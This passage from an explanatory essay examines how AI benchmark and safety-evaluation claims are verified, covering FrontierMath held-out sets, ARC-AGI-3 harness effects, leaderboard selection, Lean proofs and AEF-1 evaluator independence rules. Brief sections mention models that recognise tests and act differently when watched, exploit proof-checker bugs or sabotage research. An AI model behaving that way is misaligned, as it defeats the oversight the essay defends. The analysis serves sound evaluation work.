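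Epoch's answer was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu at first wrote as though this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but The Decoder quotes him as saying Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the new set. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the wording of those 50 problems. He had a point, since a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Withholding only the solutions protects well against accidental leaks but less well against deliberate cheating.

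The later arrangement is stricter for the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest set, Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. The split can reveal signs of cheating, because a model that had memorised answers should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer holds. GPT-5.4 Pro's results were as follows:

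| Set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them came from the held-out set. These results are good evidence that OpenAI did not get its scores by memorising answers. They are weaker evidence against a small advantage, because Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so each one is worth five percentage points.

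A held-out set doesn't fix mistakes in the test itself. Evaluators who use the same wrong answer key will all mark a correct solution wrong. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after rechecking the problems and finding errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses this beside the results and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement.

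Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has since introduced 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there were no answers for a sponsor to see. Computer programs can check a proposed solution, and Epoch sells access to them on the same terms to everyone. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work. A later collection contains 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026. Solutions will eventually be published and enter training data, so Epoch may have to drop problems solved before a given model's training ended and compare models on the rest.

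In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched a programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which it tests models on data that their developers have never had. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute unpublished datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text, with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

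NIST withholds the data from developers and provides common metrics and scoring, which fixes most of what went wrong with FrontierMath. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST warned that the early tests were too few to predict performance in general and that a published result was not a government endorsement.

### Who ran the model?

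When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* treated the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmark scores more closely. OpenAI had not necessarily reported anything false. Its chief research officer had said in December that the score came from "aggressive" settings, meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each question. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch used. Epoch's test showed what customers could expect from the released model, but it did not test whether OpenAI had obtained 25% under its own conditions.

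Companies also change their test conditions from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, OpenAI reported results on only 477 tasks for a long time. Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for the next. It later averaged scores over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for another, and it turned extended reasoning off and then on again. Each choice may have had a good reason, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable.

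Outside evaluators have to make the same choices. The harness, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory during a test, can matter more than who runs the test. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games with no instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, wrote the games and runs the official tests.

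In July 2026 OpenAI complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which seemed oddly low for a model that could finish much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of the record instead of deleting them (it calls this compaction), as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

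OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a fault and ran the comparison itself, but it explained the mechanism and named the settings, so others could test its argument. ARC Prize tested it when OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, both on games that ARC Prize had not made public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
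|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra, including retained reasoning. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness than in its best result on the Standard harness.

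The two figures support different claims, and knowing who ran the tests doesn't help us decide which to believe, because the same organisation ran both. ARC Prize applies the Standard harness to every company's models, so the 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with a rival or an older model. The 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do in these games when it works as OpenAI intended. It doesn't show how far ahead Astra is, because a rival might gain just as much from its own developer's memory features.

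The most widely spread comparison mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol. When OpenAI launched Astra, it quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it "the best model we've ever tested", which is true on either harness. Neither result shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn whatever a person can. ARC Prize said it was not claiming this, and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

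ARC Prize also did not fully control the test. Astra stayed on OpenAI's computers, which puts the test near the borrowed-sample rung on the ladder of checks. The Provider Adapter passes along reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so an outsider who runs the test can count the model's actions but cannot fully see how it chose them.

Most published benchmark scores have no score from another party to compare them with. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, along with whatever documentation they could find. They recorded whether each result came from the developer (first-party) or from someone else (third-party). Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

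When only one party reported a result, that party was not always the developer. Results reported only by developers made up 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task over many steps. The share was 12.5% on general benchmarks and only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A second party's results would be especially valuable on agentic benchmarks because those scores depend heavily on the harness.

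When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The share is only 7.2% among all pairings with more than one reporting party, so the rate of disagreement depends a good deal on which results are treated as comparable. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation. Reuel and colleagues did not measure dishonesty, and the disagreements could come from different settings as easily as from a biased developer.

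Readers usually cannot find out which, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the study's software missed. But by this measure outsiders also documented their tests poorly, so a third-party score may be free of the developer's influence and still be impossible for anyone else to reproduce.

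### Which runs were reported?

Even a score from an outside test can mislead if the developer ran the test many times and published the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies often quote.

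Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model on LMArena's site and chosen which one to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received different scores, with other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete in the same ranking, so they had a stake in the complaint. LMArena disputed parts of the study and invited every company to submit more models for testing.

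Arithmetic shows why it matters how many attempts there were. In the first section's illustrative test, which a true claim passes 90% of the time and a false one 5%, a single pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 18. Now suppose that the developer makes *n* independent attempts and reports a pass if any of them succeeds. A false claim fails all *n* attempts with probability 0.95 to the power *n*, so the chance that it yields at least one pass is

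1 − 0.95ⁿ

With ten attempts, this is about 40%. A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once in ten, so the reported pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by roughly 1 / 0.40, or 2.5. The last column of the table assumes the reader started at even odds.

| Attempts | Chance that a false claim passes at least once | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
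| 1 | 5% | 18 | about 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 7.0 | about 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | about 71% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.3 | about 57% |

A published pass may be nearly worthless even if nobody falsified any of the runs and an outside organisation was in charge of the test.

If the developer had reported all ten attempts, and only one had passed, the reader would have concluded the opposite, because a true claim would almost never fail nine times out of ten.

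The calculation assumes that the attempts are unconnected. Versions of one model are similar and tend to pass or fail together, so a false claim's chance of passing would usually fall somewhere between 5% and 40%. A company may also test many versions innocently, to find the best one to release. It can correct for the effect of choosing the best score by testing the chosen version again on fresh questions. A pass on the second test is worth 18 again, because the luck that helped the version win the first time does not carry over. Chatbot Arena does something similar when visitors keep voting after a release.

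Independent verification only works if the company releases the version that it tested. The Llama 4 entry that reached second place on Chatbot Arena was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

ARC Prize avoided selective reporting by publishing Astra's results for every effort level on both harnesses. The 99.9% was the best of six scores on the Provider Adapter, but the worst was 96.7%, so choosing the best made little difference. Developers could go further and commit to a number of runs before they start. The field for a link to such a registered plan was empty for every benchmark in the material that Reuel and colleagues collected.

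### Who marked the answers?

A computer can mark a multiple-choice or single-number answer, but somebody has to judge an essay or a mathematical proof. In July 2025, two companies made nearly the same claim but relied on different judges.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems, each worth seven points, and expects full written proofs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six under the students' time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum score for a gold medal in 2025.

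OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists to mark its model's proofs, and all three had to agree on each score. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. The official marking was better evidence because the coordinators had the marking scheme, had just applied it to hundreds of students, and were not chosen by Google. Small differences in strictness mattered because both models scored exactly at the gold threshold, and losing one point would have meant silver.

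OpenAI made up much of the difference by publishing its proofs, which any mathematician could then mark again. Doing so is a reproduction in the strict sense, takes an expert a few hours, and is much easier than checking a published percentage.

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, but the organisers said they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether a person had helped. Google's announcement made this limit of official marking easy to miss. Both companies ran their own models, so Google's gold medal was no more independent than OpenAI's in terms of who ran the test.

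In 2026 companies reported perfect scores of 42 points. A strict marker could overturn a perfect score by deducting one point, but a model could lose a few points and probably still keep its gold medal. A company's own marking is therefore decent evidence that its model reached medal standard, but weaker evidence that the work was flawless.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Checking them all by hand would take years of expert time, but many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a computer can do most of the checking for those.

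A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. It rejects a proof with even one invalid step, however plausible the argument. Anyone can run the kernel, and the result is the same on OpenAI's computers as on a critic's, so for this part of the work it doesn't matter whether the person checking is independent.

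Selective reporting does no harm here either. Repeated attempts were a problem in the calculation above because a false claim had a 5% chance of passing each time. That chance is close to zero with a proof checker, so a proof that passes after a thousand failures is as good as one that passes on the first attempt.

A reader does have to check whether a Lean proof fills a gap with a placeholder or adds new axioms, which could assume the conclusion. Lean allows both, but they are easy to detect because it can list everything a proof takes for granted. A bug in Lean's kernel is harder to rule out, but programmers have written separate kernels that can recheck the same proof.

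Epoch AI considered using Lean for its Open Problems benchmark but decided against it. It noted that the foundations of many fields do not yet exist in Lean, and that even when a problem can be stated in Lean, the ideas needed to solve it may be missing there. It also expected that Lean still had obscure bugs, which an AI system might exploit.

The larger risk is that the formal theorem does not match the claim in the manuscript. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one. That statement is true under Lean's definition of subtraction but false in ordinary arithmetic. In research mathematics, a statement may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make a theorem trivial or change its subject. A theorem can also be true only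 because nothing satisfies its conditions.

The kernel cannot detect any of this, because it has no access to the English version. A mathematician has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they express the claim. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but an outsider is most useful here. If the model that misinterpreted the problem also translated it into Lean, the error will be in both versions, and a colleague who worked on the translation may read the intended meaning into it.

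People also have to judge whether a result is new. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, Epoch AI found that it had apparently shortcut much of the work by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. The answer was correct, but less of an achievement than it looked.

A checked proof also doesn't show how much a person helped or how many problems the model attempted before it produced 722 manuscripts, and outsiders cannot try the model themselves. A mathematician can accept a theorem from this collection because of its Lean proof without accepting any claim about the model's success rate. The manuscripts without formal proofs need ordinary refereeing, and OpenAI has warned that they could contain errors.

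## What conditions must a third-party safety evaluation meet?

To check a claim that a model is safe, people have to test the model and judge what the results mean, because no computer program can check such a claim the way Lean checks a proof. Readers therefore need to know the conditions under which those people worked. Which conditions matter most depends on what the developer wanted them to do.

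### Three jobs for an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, gives third-party assessments three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check work the developer has already done. They may rerun the developer's tests, usually focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may review the method, asking for instance whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Or they may check the whole argument from the test results to the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws that these reviewers look for, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none.

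An assessor reviewing a developer's evaluation needs the developer's records and the freedom to disagree, but doesn't need its own method. However, an assessor that reuses the developer's prompts and scoring will also repeat a large share of the developer's errors. An assessor that reviews only the method will miss mistakes made while running the tests, and one that reviews only documents will learn how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work under attack.

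When assessors test robustness, they choose their own methods, which can include trying to get around the model's safeguards as a criminal might. IEEE's technical independence matters most here. If the developer picks the methods or can veto them, the evaluation turns back into confirmation. Testing robustness is also the job most likely to reduce shared error, because a fault in the developer's tests does not carry over to tests that somebody else designed.

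The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. For example, a developer that employs few virologists might hire some to design a test of whether its model could assist with a biological weapon, or it might bring in extra testers before a launch. The virologists need very little independence for this work, and ISO/IEC would class them as a first party if they worked under the developer's control. But if a system card lists their work under "external evaluation", readers will wrongly assume that somebody checked the developer's claim.

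The Forum describes what its members do and does not prescribe a standard. According to the Forum, the developer engages assessors at the times and depths it expects to be most informative, so the developer making a claim also decides how closely others examine it.

### Control and disclosure in AEF-1

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The Forum is separate from the developers' association. AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard. Readers will therefore use the standard to judge the organisations that wrote it, along with other evaluators.

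To meet Clause 2.2, an evaluator must be able to state that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This covers much of what IEEE means by managerial and financial independence.

Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed" any conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. It includes more specific questions, such as whether any staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", and also covers equity stakes.

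These clauses disqualify an evaluator that the developer controls, but only require conflicts of interest to be made public. This is sensible in a small field, where banning every tie would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. But disclosure only helps if the disclosure questions reveal those ties.

Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that AEF-1's requirements don't ensure that an evaluator is independent. He imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and founds an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity pays for the group. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these ties.

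### Testing the objections against the clauses

The first objection is to the word "simultaneously", because someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Academic journals usually ask about a period of years. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman describes three cases. A METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the November 2026 assessment of the company, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, which listed them as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a risk report covering OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

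The general duty in clause 2.4 is wider than the specific question, since it covers a pending job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR apparently made public a tie that the question had missed. The case of the former OpenAI employee shows why a general duty isn't enough. It relies on evaluators to judge which of their own ties are relevant, and they are badly placed to do so. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would catch most of the ties that the present one misses.

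The objection about family is similar. On relatives, AEF-1 mainly covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Its specific questions don't cover a sibling's shares or a close friendship with the people under evaluation. The general duty could again cover such ties, but only if the evaluator thinks to mention them.

Competitors are a harder case, because clause 2.2 forbids control only by the provider of the system under test. Under that clause, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Clause 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but would not stop the evaluation. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the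 company.

He is right about the text, but the AI Evaluator Forum was stricter in its September 2026 open letter. There it asks that no frontier AI company own or govern embedded evaluators, which would exclude a rival's subsidiary. A minority stake like Anthropic's might still be allowed. Medicine has a rule between disclosure and a ban. According to Bak-Coleman, the two main American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could likewise let a member with ties to a rival AI company run tests but not decide what the results mean for risk.

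Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the conflict of interest created by an evaluator's hope of future access. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. Nearly every evaluator of closed models has this conflict, so readers learn almost nothing from its disclosure. Evaluators do seem to keep relations with developers in mind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, says that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, and a comparison could mislead if the companies supplied different evidence, but readers might well want to know which company had the weaker safeguards.

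The last objection is that a donor to an evaluator can hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company. Clause 2.2 covers financial control by the developer, but it does not cover an investor in the developer who also pays for the evaluation. How much such money matters is a question about funding in general.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) described shared board members, donors and former employers among the Forum's twelve member organisations. People involved in AEF-1 responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the standard's rules on independence. Their reply shows they took the problem seriously, but it doesn't answer the objections he made to those rules in his critique of AEF-1, published five days after the paper.

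Better questions would easily fix most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman documents ties but no distorted findings, so his evidence does not establish his claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". METR's companion review of Anthropic's risk report also disagreed with the company on an important point. Still, outsiders usually cannot see whether a tie changed a finding, which is why disclosure rules should be strict and AEF-1 should be tightened.

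### Access, time and control of the analysis

The remaining conditions in AEF-1 concern the evaluation work. Adan and colleagues summarise them as requiring that an evaluator have technical access, enough computing power and time, and control over the analysis, and be transparent about methods.

At minimum, the evaluator must be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine its internals. An evaluator who has to submit a fixed list of questions in advance cannot follow up on a strange answer. The evaluator also needs enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, not just one pass through a benchmark. A first attempt to get a model to do something difficult often fails because of the prompt or the tools, and the tester learns from the failure and tries again.

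Time also limits what evaluators can find, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered. AEF-1 calls for enough time for a thorough assessment. How much is enough depends on the claim. Confirming that a model can solve a given task may take an afternoon, while checking that it will not sabotage its developer's research could take a team months.

Controlling the analysis means deciding what to test, which methods to use and how to present the results. An evaluator may control only some of these. METR, for example, reached its own conclusions about Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence behind them.

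Transparency is the one condition that depends heavily on the evaluator. Reuel and colleagues found that outside testers often leave out the settings others would need to repeat their benchmark results, and developers' redactions can't explain all of these omissions. With a filled-in checklist, readers can at least see which conditions an evaluation failed to meet. They still have to decide what the failures imply, and failing the access condition has serious implications.

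### How weak access produces false reassurance

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because its training makes it refuse, or because the test harness discards its notes, and these failures can look the same from outside.

The test harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings. If the games had measured a dangerous capability and the threshold for concern had been between the two scores, testers using the original harness would have judged the model safe. OpenAI knew how its own products manage memory, which an outsider might have taken a long time to work out.

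Weak access to a model is much better for showing that it is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If testers who can only send prompts get a model to write working attack software, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, someone with better tools might still succeed.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a clean result is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and let *d* be the chance that the testers draw it out if it is there. Assume that they never raise a false alarm. After they find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is

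*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 20%. The values of *d* below are illustrative.

| Chance of drawing out the ability (*d*) | Probability of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 15% |
| 60% | about 9% |
| 90% | about 2% |

In the top row, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 20% to about 15%, which is no basis for calling it safe. Hiring more testers may not help. Five unconnected teams, each with a 30% chance of finding the problem, would bring the probability down to about 4% if they all found nothing. But if they all fail because the model refuses the same kinds of prompt, it stays at about 15%, even though a press release could truthfully state that five independent organisations had found nothing.

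Safety evaluations are harder to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested, because an evaluator who sees only the replies has little way to tell whether a model would behave as well unobserved. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, concludes that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

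### Grading the access and grading the audit

Two schemes that appeared in January 2026 would let evaluators state how strong their check was. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, and one of the schemes was designed with that code in mind. That scheme treats access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, and proposes three access levels. The last column of the table gives the strongest claim that a clean result could reasonably support.

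| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies | Minimal | These testers did not get the dangerous behaviour with these prompts |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets a partial view of the internals | Substantial | The behaviour is hard to draw out even for testers who know a good deal about the model |
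| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings fully | Comprehensive | The ability is probably absent, if the testers were skilled and had enough time |

Testers with white-box access can adjust the weights of a copy of the model to train it to stop refusing requests, then see what it can do. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. Methods for reading a model's internals are immature, though, so testers may still miss an ability even at AL3.

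The second scheme grades the whole audit, including the developer's conduct. It comes from work on what Miles Brundage calls frontier AI auditing in *The Launch of AVERI*. In these audits, third parties verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on how to do this. The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive its auditors.

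An auditor at AAL-1 can conclude that the evidence it saw supported the claim during the audit, but it has to take a good deal on trust and cannot say what happened afterwards. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which relied heavily on the company's records, belong near this end of the scale. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, the auditor should have to rely progressively less on the company's word, so its conclusions can cover more of what the company does and remain valid for longer. An auditor at AAL-4 could say that the claim was still true today and that a breach would probably come to light. A government would need similar assurance to rely on a rival country's promises about AI. AAL-4 remains an aspiration, since even the best third-party AI assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

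A high grade on one scheme does not imply a high grade on the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer could give an evaluator a model's complete weights for two weeks, which would be excellent model access, without disclosing that it has a stronger model. An auditor could spend years inside the company, reading its records and interviewing its staff, without having the tools to elicit any of its models' capabilities.

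### Access is not evidence

When the leading companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators in, Brookings asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. The point in the title of its publication, that access is not evidence, is a good answer to companies that describe an evaluation mainly by how much access they gave. Evaluators still have to use that access to collect evidence.

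Evaluators need to use their access to run a test that could have counted against the developer's claim. They also need a say in what material they receive. Even ten thousand internal documents are weaker evidence than they seem if the developer chose them. Frolov and Mourik found this problem with the Majorana paper, which left out some measurements. A developer trying to help could cause the same problem by sending only what its staff thought relevant.

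The results must also apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told Huo that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many agents working together, because each step adds new sources of variation. Better access does little to help, because an evaluator who knows everything about how a model behaved in 500 staged situations must still guess how it will behave in a new situation, including a real one.

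A statement that an evaluator had full access should make readers less suspicious that the developer hid something, but it does not show that the evaluator learned anything. A short explanation of which results would have changed the evaluator's conclusions is often more informative than a long list of the systems it could access.

### Who designs the test and who controls the machines

AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have enough access to do an evaluation. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can get and keep such access on its own terms. Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

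They divide power into two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes setting the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and the lesser power to contribute tasks or data to a framework others set. Infrastructure authority is control over what an evaluation runs on, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model. The two combine in four ways.

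| Configuration | Position of the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Contributes data or tasks to other people's evaluation | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | Designs the evaluation but cannot run or sustain it alone | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | Designs and runs it, within tight resources | Lelapa AI |
| Execution without design | Runs tests that others designed | EU AI Office |

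The African evidence comes from documents about projects between November 2022 and December 2025. Adan and colleagues assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and kept 12 projects, four of them led from outside Africa. African researchers often supplied the data, language knowledge and tasks, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and the framework. Two of the projects ran no models. One criticised a medical benchmark, and the other reviewed research on AI in African universities. These were among the few cases in which African researchers had full authority over the framework, partly, it seems, because criticism needs no computing credits.

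A shortage of money and machines in African institutions cannot fully explain this division of labour if a well-funded European office also ends up with only half of the authority. Adan and colleagues tested that explanation by looking at three joint exercises by ten governmental institutes, most of them in rich countries, and found the same division. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while others contributed pieces. Kenya moved up from annotating data to designing tasks. The members have since renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the group's new focus as the science behind evaluations.

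Evaluators with only design authority never got beyond partial independence, but this finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. The cases are better evidence of how common the split is than of how it affects the findings. The published record may also omit some of an institute's work, and twelve projects are too few to support firm general claims.

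The distinction is still useful, especially for a type of dependence that AEF-1 does not capture well. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from an AI or cloud company as only partly the evaluator's. On that reasoning, no outside evaluator of a closed model has full infrastructure authority, because the developer controls the model itself. Anthropic could prevent METR's next assessment by declining to host it, however free METR is in other respects. Removing this dependence would require a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw when it dislikes the findings, rather than more generous credits.

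### Secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to resist such a right. Somebody who steals a model's weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Details of how the safeguards work could help people defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because the methods would reveal trade secrets or the developer cannot share the equipment securely. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report by arguing that including the missing details would have worsened the risks METR had come to measure.

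Some of these concerns are about safety and others are about money, and outsiders can have trouble telling them apart. A developer can describe almost any embarrassing detail as commercially sensitive. But theft of the weights is a real risk, and every extra person with access adds to it.

Developers can manage much of the security risk of giving outside evaluators access without weakening the evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists measures such as company-managed devices, background checks on evaluators, session time limits, escorts and activity logs. It also suggests confidentiality agreements and rules for how evaluators store or delete their notes. An evaluator can run the same tests on a locked-down laptop in the developer's office.

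Other precautions reduce evaluators' independence. If the developer logs every query, it can see what the evaluators suspect before they finish. The same paper warns that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine an assessment, or at least its credibility. An evaluator who must leave all notes behind might be unable to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

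*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' confidential information. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions can train its next model to answer them, as people feared with FrontierMath, and the evaluator then needs a new test. If the questions describe how to build a weapon, neither side may want the other to keep a copy.

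The paper explores cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. In one, the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions into a sealed computing environment that neither can look inside, and only the scores come out. This suits a fixed test with automatic marking much better than exploratory work, in which the tester has to read a strange answer and think of the next question.

Developers and evaluators would also find it easier to trust each other if developers did not have to vet each evaluator from scratch. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that standards bodies write common technical protocols for access and that national authorities accredit third-party evaluators. A developer would then find it harder to reject a critical evaluator on security grounds, because a national authority would already have judged that the evaluator could protect confidential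 information.

Security rules harm an evaluation least when they govern where evaluators work and what they may take out of the building. If the developer also uses them to choose the tests or remove a conclusion, the evaluation no longer meets AEF-1's condition on control of the analysis, even if there were good reasons for secrecy.

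## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling an evaluator's finances and requires the evaluator to disclose other ties, on the theory that money can bias an evaluator's findings. The best evidence for this is a field experiment on pollution auditors in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

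### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

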